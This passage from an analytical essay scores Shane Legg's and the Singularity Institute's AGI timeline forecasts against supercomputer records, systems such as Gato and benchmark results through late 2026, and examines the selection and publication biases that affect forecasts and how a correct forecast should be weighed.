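| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Legg | 1 | 2018 | 2028 | 2050 |

The most-cited authors, who had the strongest technical records, gave a median date 22 years later than Legg's. The people at the AGI conferences, who were on average less distinguished, gave a median ten years earlier than the most-cited authors did. The poll is an imperfect test because the groups were small and made up of volunteers, and many of the most-cited authors were known for work in areas of AI other than machine learning. But it gives no sign that greater expertise brought people closer to Legg's date.

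Moravec and Kurzweil are evidence against this explanation, since they reached dates fairly close to Legg's without his training. Moravec's field was robotics. Kurzweil is a weaker example, because he became known for machines that recognised printed text and speech. Such machines have to learn from examples, so he knew a good deal about what early machine learning could do. But neither man needed that knowledge for the forecast, which requires an estimate of the brain's speed and a hardware trend.

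### Training, hardware trends and willingness to think about AGI

By his own account, Legg had settled on his date for AGI by 2001, two years before he began his doctorate, so nothing he learned from Hutter or at the Gatsby Unit can have produced it. This is the strongest evidence that his forecast did not come from technical training. His training may have helped him keep to the forecast, though. A machine-learning researcher in 2009 could see that graphics cards and deep networks were improving quickly, and someone without that knowledge might have lost confidence during the disappointing years.

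Belief in hardware trends explains the date better than training in machine learning does. People who used those trends to predict AGI mostly arrived at a year between 2020 and 2040, whatever their field, because their estimates of the brain's computing power and of hardware growth implied dates in roughly that range. Their forecasts weren't independent, since Legg took the idea from Kurzweil and they all used much the same calculation. Belief in the trends also didn't determine the date by itself, since Yudkowsky shared it in 2001 and predicted AGI for around 2008.

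Many researchers never chose a forecasting method because they avoided the question. Gwern argues that AI researchers base their forecasts on no coherent model of how progress happens, and that they mainly want to reassure the public and remain respectable. He writes that they would make the same public statements whether or not the scaling hypothesis was true. His claim is harsh, and he can't know what they thought in private, but it agrees with Legg's observation that the AGI researchers he knew left the subject out of their papers for fear of looking like cranks.

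A forecast like Legg's therefore required a willingness to think about AGI. That willingness may explain why the median at the AGI conferences was earlier, but it can't explain the twelve years between that median and his. The Institute's staff thought about AGI as much as anyone, and many of them concluded that nobody could predict when it would arrive.

Of the three explanations, belief in hardware trends accounts for most of the difference in dates. Legg's training had more influence on how he expected people to build AGI, and it gave him a real advantage over Yudkowsky on that question. Kurzweil, who had some technical experience, trusted the hardware trends and was happy to discuss AGI in public, predicted it for 2029, almost the same year as Legg's average. But Legg had read Kurzweil before he made his forecast, so the two aren't independent evidence that the combination matters.

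## How the forecasts stand at the end of 2026

Most of the dates that Legg and the Institute's circle gave have passed. The table scores their dated predictions as of late November 2026, along with two undated ones that later events bear on.

| Prediction | Made | What had happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg: fastest computer at about $10^{18}$ FLOPS by 2020 | 2009 | $4.4 \times 10^{17}$ in November 2020, $1.1 \times 10^{18}$ in mid-2022 | Close, about a year and a half late |
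| Legg: $10^{20}$ FLOPS before 2030 | 2009 | $2.2 \times 10^{18}$ in November 2026 | Almost certain to fail on his measure |
| Legg: a "proto-AGI" by the end of 2019 | 2011 | Separate systems in 2019, most of the abilities in one system in 2022 | Late |
| Legg: AGI is close once a machine learns many games and transfers what it understood | 2011 | Partly achieved | Open |
| Legg: AGI most likely in 2025 | 2009, 2011 | No AGI, by his own account | Missed, but his range runs to 2036 |
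| Legg: even odds of AGI by 2028 | 2011 | Not yet due | Open |
| Yudkowsky and colleagues: AI beyond human level between 2005 and 2020 | 2001 | Nobody had built one by 2020 | Failed |
| Yudkowsky: a small team with little compute gets there first | 2011 | The largest companies lead | Open, but looks unlikely |

### The fastest computers

Legg stated his hardware predictions in LINPACK speeds, the measure the TOP500 project uses to rank the world's fastest computers twice a year. In a comment under the 2009 post, which Fernhout reproduces, Gwern said he had logged the 2020 prediction on a forecast-tracking website. TOP500's *November 2020* (2020) lists Fugaku, a Japanese machine, as the leader at the deadline, with 442 petaFLOPS. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was the first machine on the list to pass $10^{18}$ FLOPS, with 1.102 exaFLOPS in TOP500's *Highlights* (2022).

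Legg's figure was therefore 2.3 times too high at the end of 2020, and the top listed supercomputer reached it about a year and a half later. But insideHPC's *Frontier Named No. 1 Supercomputer on TOP500 List* (2022) notes that by many accounts China already had two exascale machines, one of which had been running for more than a year, though nobody had submitted them to the list. If that machine started in early 2021, Legg missed by only a few months. He had expected the top speed to double about every fourteen months, and from Roadrunner in 2008 to Fugaku in 2020 it doubled about every seventeen, which is a good result for an eleven-year extrapolation.

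His forecast for 2030 looks much less accurate. The fastest machine in November 2026 was China's LineShine, at 2.198 exaFLOPS, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). To reach $10^{20}$ before 2030, the top speed would have to rise 45-fold in about three years, doubling every seven months. The last doubling took four years, from Frontier to LineShine, which entered the list in June 2026. At that rate, the top speed would reach $10^{20}$ around 2048. All 500 machines on the list together total about $2 \times 10^{19}$. Legg had allowed for growth to slow after 2020, but only to a doubling every eighteen months.

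Chips are still improving, but most new ones go into machines outside the TOP500 list. Only 27 new machines entered the November 2026 list, the fewest since it began in 1993, and the top ten had not changed since June. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) quotes TOP500's organisers as saying that growth has shifted to "AI factories" and that five American companies owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

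Epoch AI measures that compute in units of the Nvidia H100, a chip that does about $10^{15}$ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. ITPro reports Epoch AI's figure for the two largest sites, Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene, as a combined 2.1 million H100-equivalents. The larger site must have at least half of these, so on paper it runs at more than $10^{21}$ FLOPS, ten times the speed Legg expected before 2030. Legg will almost certainly be wrong on the measure he named in advance. But he wanted the number as a guide to what AI researchers would have available, and for that purpose it was too low.

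### Why LINPACK is a poor guide to training

LINPACK requires 64-bit numbers, which are accurate to about sixteen decimal digits, because rounding errors can build up when a machine solves a large system of equations. Developers can train neural networks with 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers because each training step is already a small, noisy correction. The circuit needed to multiply two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length, so a chip designed for short numbers can do many more multiplications at once.

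The difference can be very large. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) describes Lux, a new machine at Oak Ridge that is capable of 317 petaFLOPS in 64-bit arithmetic and peaks at 20 exaFLOPS in the 8-bit arithmetic used for training, 63 times as much. LineShine uses only general-purpose processors and gains a factor of just 3.6 when it moves to mixed precision, which brings it to about 8 exaFLOPS. Lux is 14th on the list, yet it might well train a network faster than the machine in first place. (A theoretical peak flatters Lux somewhat, since no real program reaches it.)

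Legg's 2009 post already mixed these units. It gave supercomputer speeds for 64-bit arithmetic, but its figure of $10^{13}$ FLOPS for a PC with two graphics cards was for 32-bit arithmetic. This made desktops look closer to supercomputers than they were on LINPACK, though the 32-bit figure was more relevant to training networks.

A speed also leaves out how long the machine runs. The compute that goes into training a model is

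$$C = S \times u \times t,$$

where $S$ is the rated speed of the chips, $u$ is the fraction of that speed the developers manage to use, and $t$ is the time in seconds. Suppose a company runs a million H100-equivalents for a hundred days at 35% of their rated speed. The total is $10^{21} \times 0.35 \times 8.6 \times 10^{6}$, or about $3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, which is ten thousand times what OpenAI used for GPT-3. LineShine, with the same assumptions and its mixed-precision speed, would manage a little over $2 \times 10^{25}$.

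From November 2020 to November 2026, the top LINPACK speed rose fivefold. Training compute for the largest models would have risen about two thousandfold at the 3.6-fold annual growth that Epoch AI measured. Someone relying only on an updated version of Legg's graph would have concluded that progress was slowing during the years when developers scaled up training fastest.

### The proto-AGI

The eight years Legg allowed for his "proto-AGI" ended at the close of 2019. By then, separate systems had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language, but nobody had combined these abilities in one system.

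Gato, which DeepMind announced in May 2022, is the usual candidate for fulfilling Legg's prediction. It was a single transformer with about 1.2 billion parameters that played Atari games, captioned pictures, held simple conversations and stacked blocks with a robot arm. At least two readers who later checked the prediction counted Gato as fulfilling it. One of them guessed that a team could have built something similar in 2019, and that nobody had tried very hard. That may be true, but it doesn't make Legg's date right, because a forecast of when people will build something also has to predict whether they'll want to build it.

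Choosing Gato is also generous to Legg. Gato couldn't process sound, and because it learned mainly by imitating recordings of expert behaviour, it was weak at solving new problems, which Legg had also asked for. Google DeepMind's later Gemini models took in text, pictures and sound, and in 2025 the company adapted them to control robots. Depending on how strictly one reads the list, Legg's forecast was two and a half to about five years too early, but he described the right kind of system when most researchers worked on one ability at a time.

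### The Institute's predictions

The 2001 prediction clearly failed. GPT-3, the most capable language model at the end of 2020, was not generally superhuman.

The basement scenario is harder to judge, because it has no date and can't be proved wrong until somebody builds AGI. A small group might still find an insight that makes most of today's hardware unnecessary. But the companies with the most capable systems are spending on a scale that no small group could match. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to spend around $205 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and related projects (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*).

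The same article also offers some support for the Institute's view. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who succeeded Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind in August 2026, said that AI models increasingly help to develop the next ones and that this is behind the recent jump in their abilities. He is not a neutral judge of his own company's progress, but he is describing a mild form of the recursive self-improvement that Yudkowsky had predicted. It is happening under human supervision at one of the world's largest companies, and Kavukcuoglu said Google would keep that supervision because it worries about losing control.

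### What is left of Legg's 2025

The year Legg had considered most likely for AGI ended without it. In December 2025, he still thought that what he calls minimal AGI was roughly two years away, according to The Decoder.

This is a smaller miss than it sounds. A log-normal distribution with the mode and mean Legg gave at the end of 2011 puts less than 8% of its probability on AGI arriving in 2025 itself. It gives a 43% chance of AGI by the end of that year and just over 50% by the end of 2026, so having no AGI by then was about as likely as not.

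The distribution also implies what Legg should think now if he had learned nothing since 2011 except that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2026. The remaining half of the probability has to be scaled up to one, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 would be

$$\frac{0.637 - 0.505}{1 - 0.505} \approx 0.27,$$

and the new median would fall in early 2031. If "by 2028" means before the year begins, the chance is only 14%.

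Legg has instead kept his estimate at a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. He gave Patel that figure in October 2023, adding that he wouldn't be surprised if AGI had not come by then. IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI* reports that he thought the available computing power was already enough. He repeated the estimate in March 2024 and December 2025. In September 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that he was still "comfortable" with it, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

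Legg has kept the same odds for the same deadline, which people often describe as unusual consistency, but as the years pass without AGI, this requires more and more optimism about the years that remain. At the end of 2026, a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2028 is nearly double what his old distribution implies, given that AGI hasn't arrived. He must have seen something since 2011 that made him more confident, or now mean something easier by AGI.

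In March 2024, according to ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024), Legg said that models still answered with the first thing they generated. He said they needed to be able to plan, criticise their own reasoning, act, observe the result and plan again. Later that year, developers released models that reason at length before answering, and agents that plan and act followed. Legg's number didn't change when the ability he had named as missing began to appear, though by the argument above it would have had to fall if nothing had appeared.

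Inc. Russia reported in late November 2026 that Legg had raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from his long-standing 50% to 65%. The report is brief and second-hand, and it doesn't distinguish minimal from full AGI, so it deserves less weight than his statement in September. If it is accurate, he now thinks AGI by the end of 2028 is more than twice as likely as his 2011 distribution would suggest.

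### What Legg means by AGI

In 2009 Legg did not define the "roughly human level" AGI he predicted, and in 2011 he only called the term vague. When he spoke to Patel in 2023, he had a definition and a test. A tester would collect a wide range of the cognitive tasks people can typically do, check that the machine does at least as well as people on all of them, and then look for new tasks on which it does worse. If the tester makes a real effort and finds none, the machine is an AGI for all practical purposes. He said the usual benchmarks did not measure several abilities, such as following a video as it plays and remembering particular recent experiences (episodic memory).

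By December 2025 Legg had divided AGI into a minimal version and a full one, which he expected to follow three to six years after the first. Only the full version requires exceptional achievements such as creating a new scientific theory or composing a symphony. The test had also become stricter, since teams of people must now fail to find a weak point after searching for months with access to every detail of the system.

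The word "minimal" suggests that Legg has lowered his standard for AGI, but his 2023 definition also concerned what people can typically do, and "roughly human level" in 2009 could easily have meant the same. The test is also much harder than anything he proposed in 2009 or 2011. If he always meant an ordinary person's abilities, his forecast hasn't slipped. If he originally meant the best that people can do, the equivalent date is now about 2031 to 2034, a slip of three to six years. His 2009 prediction is too vague to show which he meant, so it is easier to defend than it should be.

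The definition doesn't require AGI to be cheap or widely used, either. At the same event in March 2024, Legg said that practical deployment was "decades away", since costs would have to come down and robotics mature. He therefore did not predict that AGI would show up quickly in employment figures.

Legg's co-founder, Demis Hassabis, uses "AGI" more strictly, to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His "Einstein Test", described in The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), is to train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein did in 1915. Ordinary people can't do that, so his definition is closer to Legg's full AGI. Yet in October 2026 Hassabis predicted AGI within two to three years, or about 2028 or 2029. That is almost the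 same year Legg gives for his easier definition, and several years before Legg expects full AGI.

Hassabis's forecast has also changed a lot in a short time. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), he was saying five to ten years in December 2025 and around 2030 in May 2026. He admitted choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and economists pay attention, which is a reason not to read too much into each change.

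### Has AGI arrived?

Executives at Nvidia and OpenAI have claimed that AGI has arrived. Legg told the *Financial Times* in September 2026 that this was premature. In 2009 he had predicted that sceptics would deny AGI when it came, and he would be among them if the executives are right.

Some of the best evidence for the executives comes from games. When the 2011 interviewer asked for a milestone that would put human-level AI within five years, Legg named learning many games and transferring understanding between them. DeepMind's Agent57 did not meet this milestone in 2020, because it trained separately on each of its 57 Atari games. ARC-AGI-3 is a better test. It is a set of small interactive games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all of them, but the best AI model scored about half a percent when the ARC Prize Foundation released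 the test in March 2026.

In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It used a standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and keeps track of what has happened. With a harness that included OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context, Astra scored 99.9%. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

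The gap between the two scores probably reflects a weakness in memory, since the model needs specially designed help to keep track of a small game. Legg listed memory in 2023 among the things that benchmarks missed, and in April 2026 Hassabis still named it as an unsolved problem, along with continual learning and consistent reasoning. People also take notes, so it is reasonable to judge the model together with its harness, but then the same harness should work on tasks its designers did not have in mind. The games are also much simpler than the streams of sight and sound that Legg described, so his milestone is only partly met.

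Models can also work on their own for much longer than before. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. Two working days is impressive, but an employer would expect a competent person to fail far fewer than half of such tasks. The tasks also come mostly from software, which is a small part of what people typically do.

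The most surprising claims come from mathematics. Inc. Russia reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had prepared it with the company's model Claude. The proof has more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. By 27 November, Andrew Sutherland of MIT had completed independent technical checks, and the proof had passed all the main ones. Mathematicians still had to make sense of the argument, and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, had not recognised it.

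If the proof holds up, it is an exceptional achievement of the kind Legg expected only from full AGI, even allowing for Alpöge's part in it. But it would have come before minimal AGI, which he expected three to six years before full AGI. Legg said in 2011 that a machine would be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others, which fits events better than his later sequence from minimal to full AGI. This unevenness also makes a spectacular result in one field weak evidence of AGI, because his test is to find the tasks a system does worst.

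On those tasks the critics still have a good case. In September the psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, disputed that Astra was AGI, according to an article in the Spanish newspaper *Expansión* headlined "AGI has arrived". Some people building these systems describe similar gaps. *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a Russian summary of an essay by Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind, lists limits in continual learning, modelling the world, making decisions and forming fundamentally new concepts. Researchers disagree about whether developers can remove these limits by extending present designs or will need new approaches, so the disagreement between Legg and the Institute is still open for the abilities these systems lack.

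By Legg's test, AGI had not arrived by the end of November 2026. Developers were publicly naming their systems' weak points, so finding them did not require months of searching.

Most other forecasters give later dates than Legg, using more demanding definitions of AGI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of a panel of experts in April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, and a group of forecasters with strong track records gave 2047. The conference participants whom Sandberg and Bostrom polled in January 2011 had also given 2050, but in answer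 to a less demanding question.

The dates on Metaculus, a forecasting site open to anyone, are much closer to Legg's. In late July 2026 the forecast for a "weakly general" AI was August 2028, and the forecast for the first general AI system, which has to meet harder conditions, was October 2032. The gap of about four years is similar to the one Legg expects between minimal and full AGI.

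## How much a forecast that looks right can prove

If a machine passes Legg's test for AGI in 2028, he will have been predicting roughly the right year for almost three decades. How strongly that suggests his method worked depends on how easily someone could have arrived at the same date without knowing anything useful.

### A database of old predictions

Much of the evidence on this comes from a collection of predictions that the Singularity Institute commissioned. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature back to 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed those 95. Stuart Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the year to which the forecaster gave even odds, or the midpoint of a range.

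Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala expected the predictions to be poor. Experts tend to judge well when they repeat a task often and quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody had received that kind of feedback on AGI dates. The predictions were scattered, often fifty years apart. The most common were for 16 to 25 years ahead, including 21 of the 62 predictions labelled as expert (34%) and 13 of the other 33 (39%). A date that far off makes the forecaster's work sound important but probably won't embarrass the forecaster during their career. Armstrong and Sotala called the clustering among experts only weak evidence that they favour such dates for this reason.

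They also tested the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people predict exciting technology will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017, practically zero, between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait. The idea came from Pattie Maes of MIT, who had noticed the pattern in predictions about copying minds into computers. That technology might save someone from dying, so the law could hold for those predictions even if it fails for AGI.

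### What the re-analysis changed

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that this finding came from misreading a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The column they took to identify experts recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of a model or an argument. Moravec and Kurzweil were each counted as both experts and non-experts, because they gave reasons for some predictions and not others.

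Armstrong then redid part of the analysis with the forecasters sorted by field. The table combines his results with medians from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a version of the collection with duplicates and survey results removed.

| Group | Dates 10–25 years ahead | Dates over 75 years ahead | Median year, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
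| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups do differ, although the medians come from only 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers and six people in each remaining group. The clustering survived the correction in every group except the last. So did the typical date. Cleaning the data cut the 95 predictions to 65, but the median of Armstrong's single-year estimates stayed at 2030. (AI Impacts' own way of reading the statements, which asks when each forecaster implied that AI would be more likely than not, puts it at 2037.)

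Another of the 2012 conclusions failed. Fifteen of the predictions had already proved wrong, and their waiting times looked much like those in the whole collection. Armstrong and Sotala inferred that newer predictions probably had the same flaws. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* uses an imaginary case to explain why this doesn't follow. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, forecasters divide evenly between predicting AGI in ten, twenty and thirty years, and there is still no AGI at the end of 2010. All the predictions from 1980 have failed, along with the ten- and twenty-year predictions from 1990 and the ten-year predictions from 2000. Ten-year predictions make up half of the failures but only a third of all predictions, even though forecasters' habits stayed the same. So if the failures match the whole collection, habits must have changed.

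Forecasts made before and after 2000 predicted similar waits for AGI. That is a problem for anyone who trusts a hardware trend to reach a certain level in a certain year, because their predicted wait should shrink as that year approaches. But someone who believes that AGI depends on an insight that is equally likely to come in any year should still expect the same wait a decade later, so they can honestly keep moving their predicted date back.

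### Where Legg fits

In 2009 Legg's most likely year for AGI was 16 years away and his mean was 19. Both fall inside the cluster, so anyone who read only that year's post could take him for another person predicting AGI in about twenty years. His mean was also within two years of the median in the database. If AGI arrives in 2028, many people who published a date will have been about as close as he was.

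Unlike somebody who always says "twenty years", Legg kept roughly the same date as it approached, as his method required. When he first named 2025, around the turn of the century, it was about 25 years away. Somebody who always said "twenty years" would have named 2029 in 2009, almost the same as Legg's mean, but 2043 in 2023, when Legg still said 2028.

That shows he was not following the twenty-year habit, but it doesn't show that he was responding to evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who joined OpenAI in 2022, repeatedly moved his forecast earlier. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, his median was around 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by that November and 2027 by the end of 2022. If AGI arrives in 2028, Kokotajlo will deserve credit for learning quickly from language models, but not for his 2018 forecast.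 Legg's claim would be much stronger, because he would have known the date before any of that evidence existed.

### Whose forecasts get remembered

In *When Might AI Outsmart Us?*, Henshall (2024) introduces Legg's forecast after one from 1960 by Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel Prize in economics. Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Journalists quote Simon because he was famous and badly wrong. If Legg is right, they will quote him because he was right, and few people will look up the forecasters who were neither right nor badly wrong.

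This matters because somebody is nearly always right. Suppose ten people know nothing about when AGI will come, and each picks an eighteen-year window that has a 20% chance of containing the date. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%.$$

In a real example from 1973, Donald Michie polled 63 people working in or around AI on when machines would reach adult human level. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a short post written on Sotala's behalf, lists the answers: one person said ten years, 16 said twenty, 20 said fifty, and 26 said more than fifty. If AGI arrives in 2028, those 26 will have been right 55 years in advance, but nobody would conclude from this that they had a method.

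Early dates are also more likely to be published. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes ten hypothetical authors writing books about the year 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and the others will probably write about something else, so a reader collecting predictions from their books finds only early ones. This may explain why Legg's date was unusual in the polls of his time but ordinary among published predictions. AI Impacts estimates that the effect moves the median by less than a decade.

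Career choice is another source of selection, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. They would therefore give early dates even if the work taught them nothing about timing. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* suggests this could account for up to two decades of the difference between forecasts by AGI researchers and those by other AI researchers, though real expertise could explain some of it. Legg fits this description closely, since he had settled on the 2020s before he began his doctorate.

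Legg has some protection against the charge that people picked him out afterwards, because his forecast was public long before anyone could know how it would turn out. Al Fin (2009), in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, repeated the dates and the 90% range that same December. Al Fin also reported that machines of $10^{18}$ FLOPS would be "commonplace by 2020", when Legg had meant only the fastest one, so it is better to score Legg's own words. But most people now know about the forecast because Legg co-founded DeepMind, which became famous because deep learning succeeded, and that success also made an early AGI more likely. A researcher with identical dates whose company had failed in 2012 would probably get no attention in 2028.

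### What an eighteen-year window is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a correct forecast should change someone's mind. Compare two explanations. On the first, Legg's method works, so his 90% for the years 2018 to 2036 was justified. On the second, his date contained no information, and AGI falls in those years only by luck. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{works} \mid \text{hit})}{P(\text{luck} \mid \text{hit})} = \frac{P(\text{works})}{P(\text{luck})} \times \frac{P(\text{hit} \mid \text{works})}{P(\text{hit} \mid \text{luck})}.$$

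A reader in 2010 might give the method a 20% chance of working, and AGI a 20% chance of arriving between 2018 and 2036 if the method is worthless. Both numbers are invented for illustration, though the Pareto rule that Fallenstein and Mennen used gives about the same figure for the second if AI research began in 1956. The ratio on the right is then 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. The starting odds of 1 to 4 become 4.5 to 4, and the reader's confidence in the method rises from 20% to 53%.

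| What happens | Chance if the method works | Chance if it was luck | Reader's new confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI between 2018 and 2036 | 90% | 20% | 53% |
| AGI later than 2036, or never | 10% | 67% | 4% |
| AGI in 2027–2029, if Legg had put 90% on those three years | 90% | 3% | 88% |

A success inside the wide window would therefore leave the reader about evenly divided between crediting the method and crediting luck. It would have been far more convincing if Legg had predicted a three-year window. Using the actual year instead of the whole window changes the result only a little. His curve from the end of 2011 puts about 13% on 2027 and 2028 together, and luck would put about 2% there, a ratio of around six. A failure would be more informative than a success, because the absence of AGI at the end of 2036 would count against the method by almost seven to one.

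These ratios apply only if the reader chose Legg before knowing the result. Someone who searches in 2028 for a forecaster who was right will find one whether or not any method works, so the ratio for that forecaster is close to one. Legg's case falls somewhere between these two. The ratio also depends on how likely the reader already thought AGI was to arrive in that period. For a reader who thought the chance was 40%, the ratio would be 2.25 instead of 4.5, and they would end up at 36%.

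The social scientist Philip Tetlock's work shows that a proper test of forecasters requires many forecasts from each person. According to Henshall, Tetlock collected 82,361 forecasts from 284 experts, about 290 each. Many of the experts did no better than chance, and the more famous ones tended to do worse. Legg's skill at forecasting AGI can't be tested this way, because he has made one forecast of it and AGI can arrive for the first time only once.

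### One hardware curve and three forecasters

Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg all pointed to the 2020s or shortly after. If they had reached that date independently, and each success favoured their methods by 4.5 to 1, the combined ratio would be $4.5^3$, or about 91. But all three compared nearly the same growth in hardware with a count of the brain's operations, and they knew one another's work or had a source in common, so their three forecasts together provide little more evidence than one would.

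The forecasters disagree about the brain's computing power, but even the hundredfold gap between Moravec's and Legg's estimates moves the date by only ten years. Their forecasts also agree less than they seem to, because they predicted different things. Moravec was mainly predicting affordable hardware, while Kurzweil told the Lex Fridman Podcast that in 2029 computers would pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to pass for a person in conversation. If all the forecasters made the same mistake, such as overlooking the compute needed for training, their agreement wouldn't reveal it.

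A forecast could get the date right for partly wrong reasons. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) propose testing a forecast that extends a trend by asking whether it would still hold if history had gone slightly differently in some respect the forecast ignores. Moore's law does well on this test, since it seems to need little more than a market economy and no great disaster. Legg's date for AGI does less well. Without a mass market for video games, cheap graphics cards might have come ten years later, and somebody might have invented the transformer in 2025 instead of 2017. Legg's graph of supercomputers could look much the same then, but AGI would probably arrive later.

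Legg's best answer is the economic argument he gave Patel, under which it matters less who finds the algorithms or how. The argument is plausible over several decades, but it can't narrow the date to within two or three years.

Legg has also spent sixteen years trying to build the AGI he predicted. DeepMind's success drew money and rivals into the field. If AGI arrives in 2028, his belief that it could be built by then will have been one of the causes.

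### What can be judged without the final date

In Legg's defence, he gave people much more to check than the year he expected AGI. Armstrong and Sotala complain that a surprising number of forecasters offered only their feelings, and recommend breaking the problem into parts, building models and making interim predictions that can be tested. Legg did a fair amount of this. He published a probability distribution, predicted hardware speeds and a proto-AGI, named the techniques he expected to matter, and reviewed his forecast every year. Readers could start scoring his predictions in 2019 without waiting for AGI.

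Legg's interim forecasts had mixed results, and they don't all test the same thing. A correct hardware forecast shows that he could extend a hardware trend, which few people doubted. His proto-AGI forecast is a better test because it connects hardware to what machines can do. He predicted the right kind of system, but a few years too early. On the evidence so far, his picture of how AI would develop deserves more trust than his dates for each stage.

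It also matters who scores a forecast. Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers assess Kurzweil's predictions from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and the volunteers found them surprisingly good, but Kurzweil's assessment of his own record was very inaccurate. Legg wrote his annual reviews himself, and "roughly human level" is vague enough that he could have misjudged his record too.

Good reasons don't guarantee an accurate forecast either. Armstrong and colleagues compare the scientists who planned the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research began, with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who attacked the field from outside. The scientists' forecasts should have been more reliable by every reasonable standard, they write, but Dreyfus turned out to be much closer to the truth.

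### The same standard for the insight-driven view

Yudkowsky and his colleagues wrongly predicted superhuman AI for around 2008, as Garfinkel and others have pointed out. After 2001, people with the insight-driven view named far fewer dates. Armstrong and Sotala give a good reason for such caution. They argue that people can predict progress fairly well when it comes from steady work and money, which they call "grind", but not when it depends on insight. In 2012 they could say of the Riemann hypothesis, their example of a problem that needs insight, only that it probably wasn't about to be solved, since it had gone unsolved for so many years, and that any estimate would need very wide error bars.

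They also say that a "Moore's law hence AI" forecast is valid only if the forecaster has shown that no new insight is needed. Legg never showed this, and the ten years he allowed for finding the algorithms were a guess.

Declining to give a date is reasonable for someone who thinks the date is unknowable, but it deserves no credit when other people's dates fail, because a view that allows AGI in any year can't be wrong about the year. Its supporters would have to say how likely they think AGI is in each year before anyone could score the view. The Pareto rule is one way to assign those probabilities, and it supplied the figures for luck in the table above. On those figures, AGI in 2028 would count against the insight-driven view by about the same modest factor that it would count for Legg, and no AGI by the end of 2036 would count for the insight-driven view by a larger factor.

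How AGI arrives could be better evidence than the date. On the insight-driven view, a new idea will make the difference, perhaps in a small group with ordinary computers. If a large company reaches AGI in 2028 by training a familiar design with more compute, that will count heavily against the view. If a small team does it that year with an idea nobody had tried, on hardware that had been available for a decade, Legg will have had the right year, but the Institute will have been right that AGI depended on a new idea.
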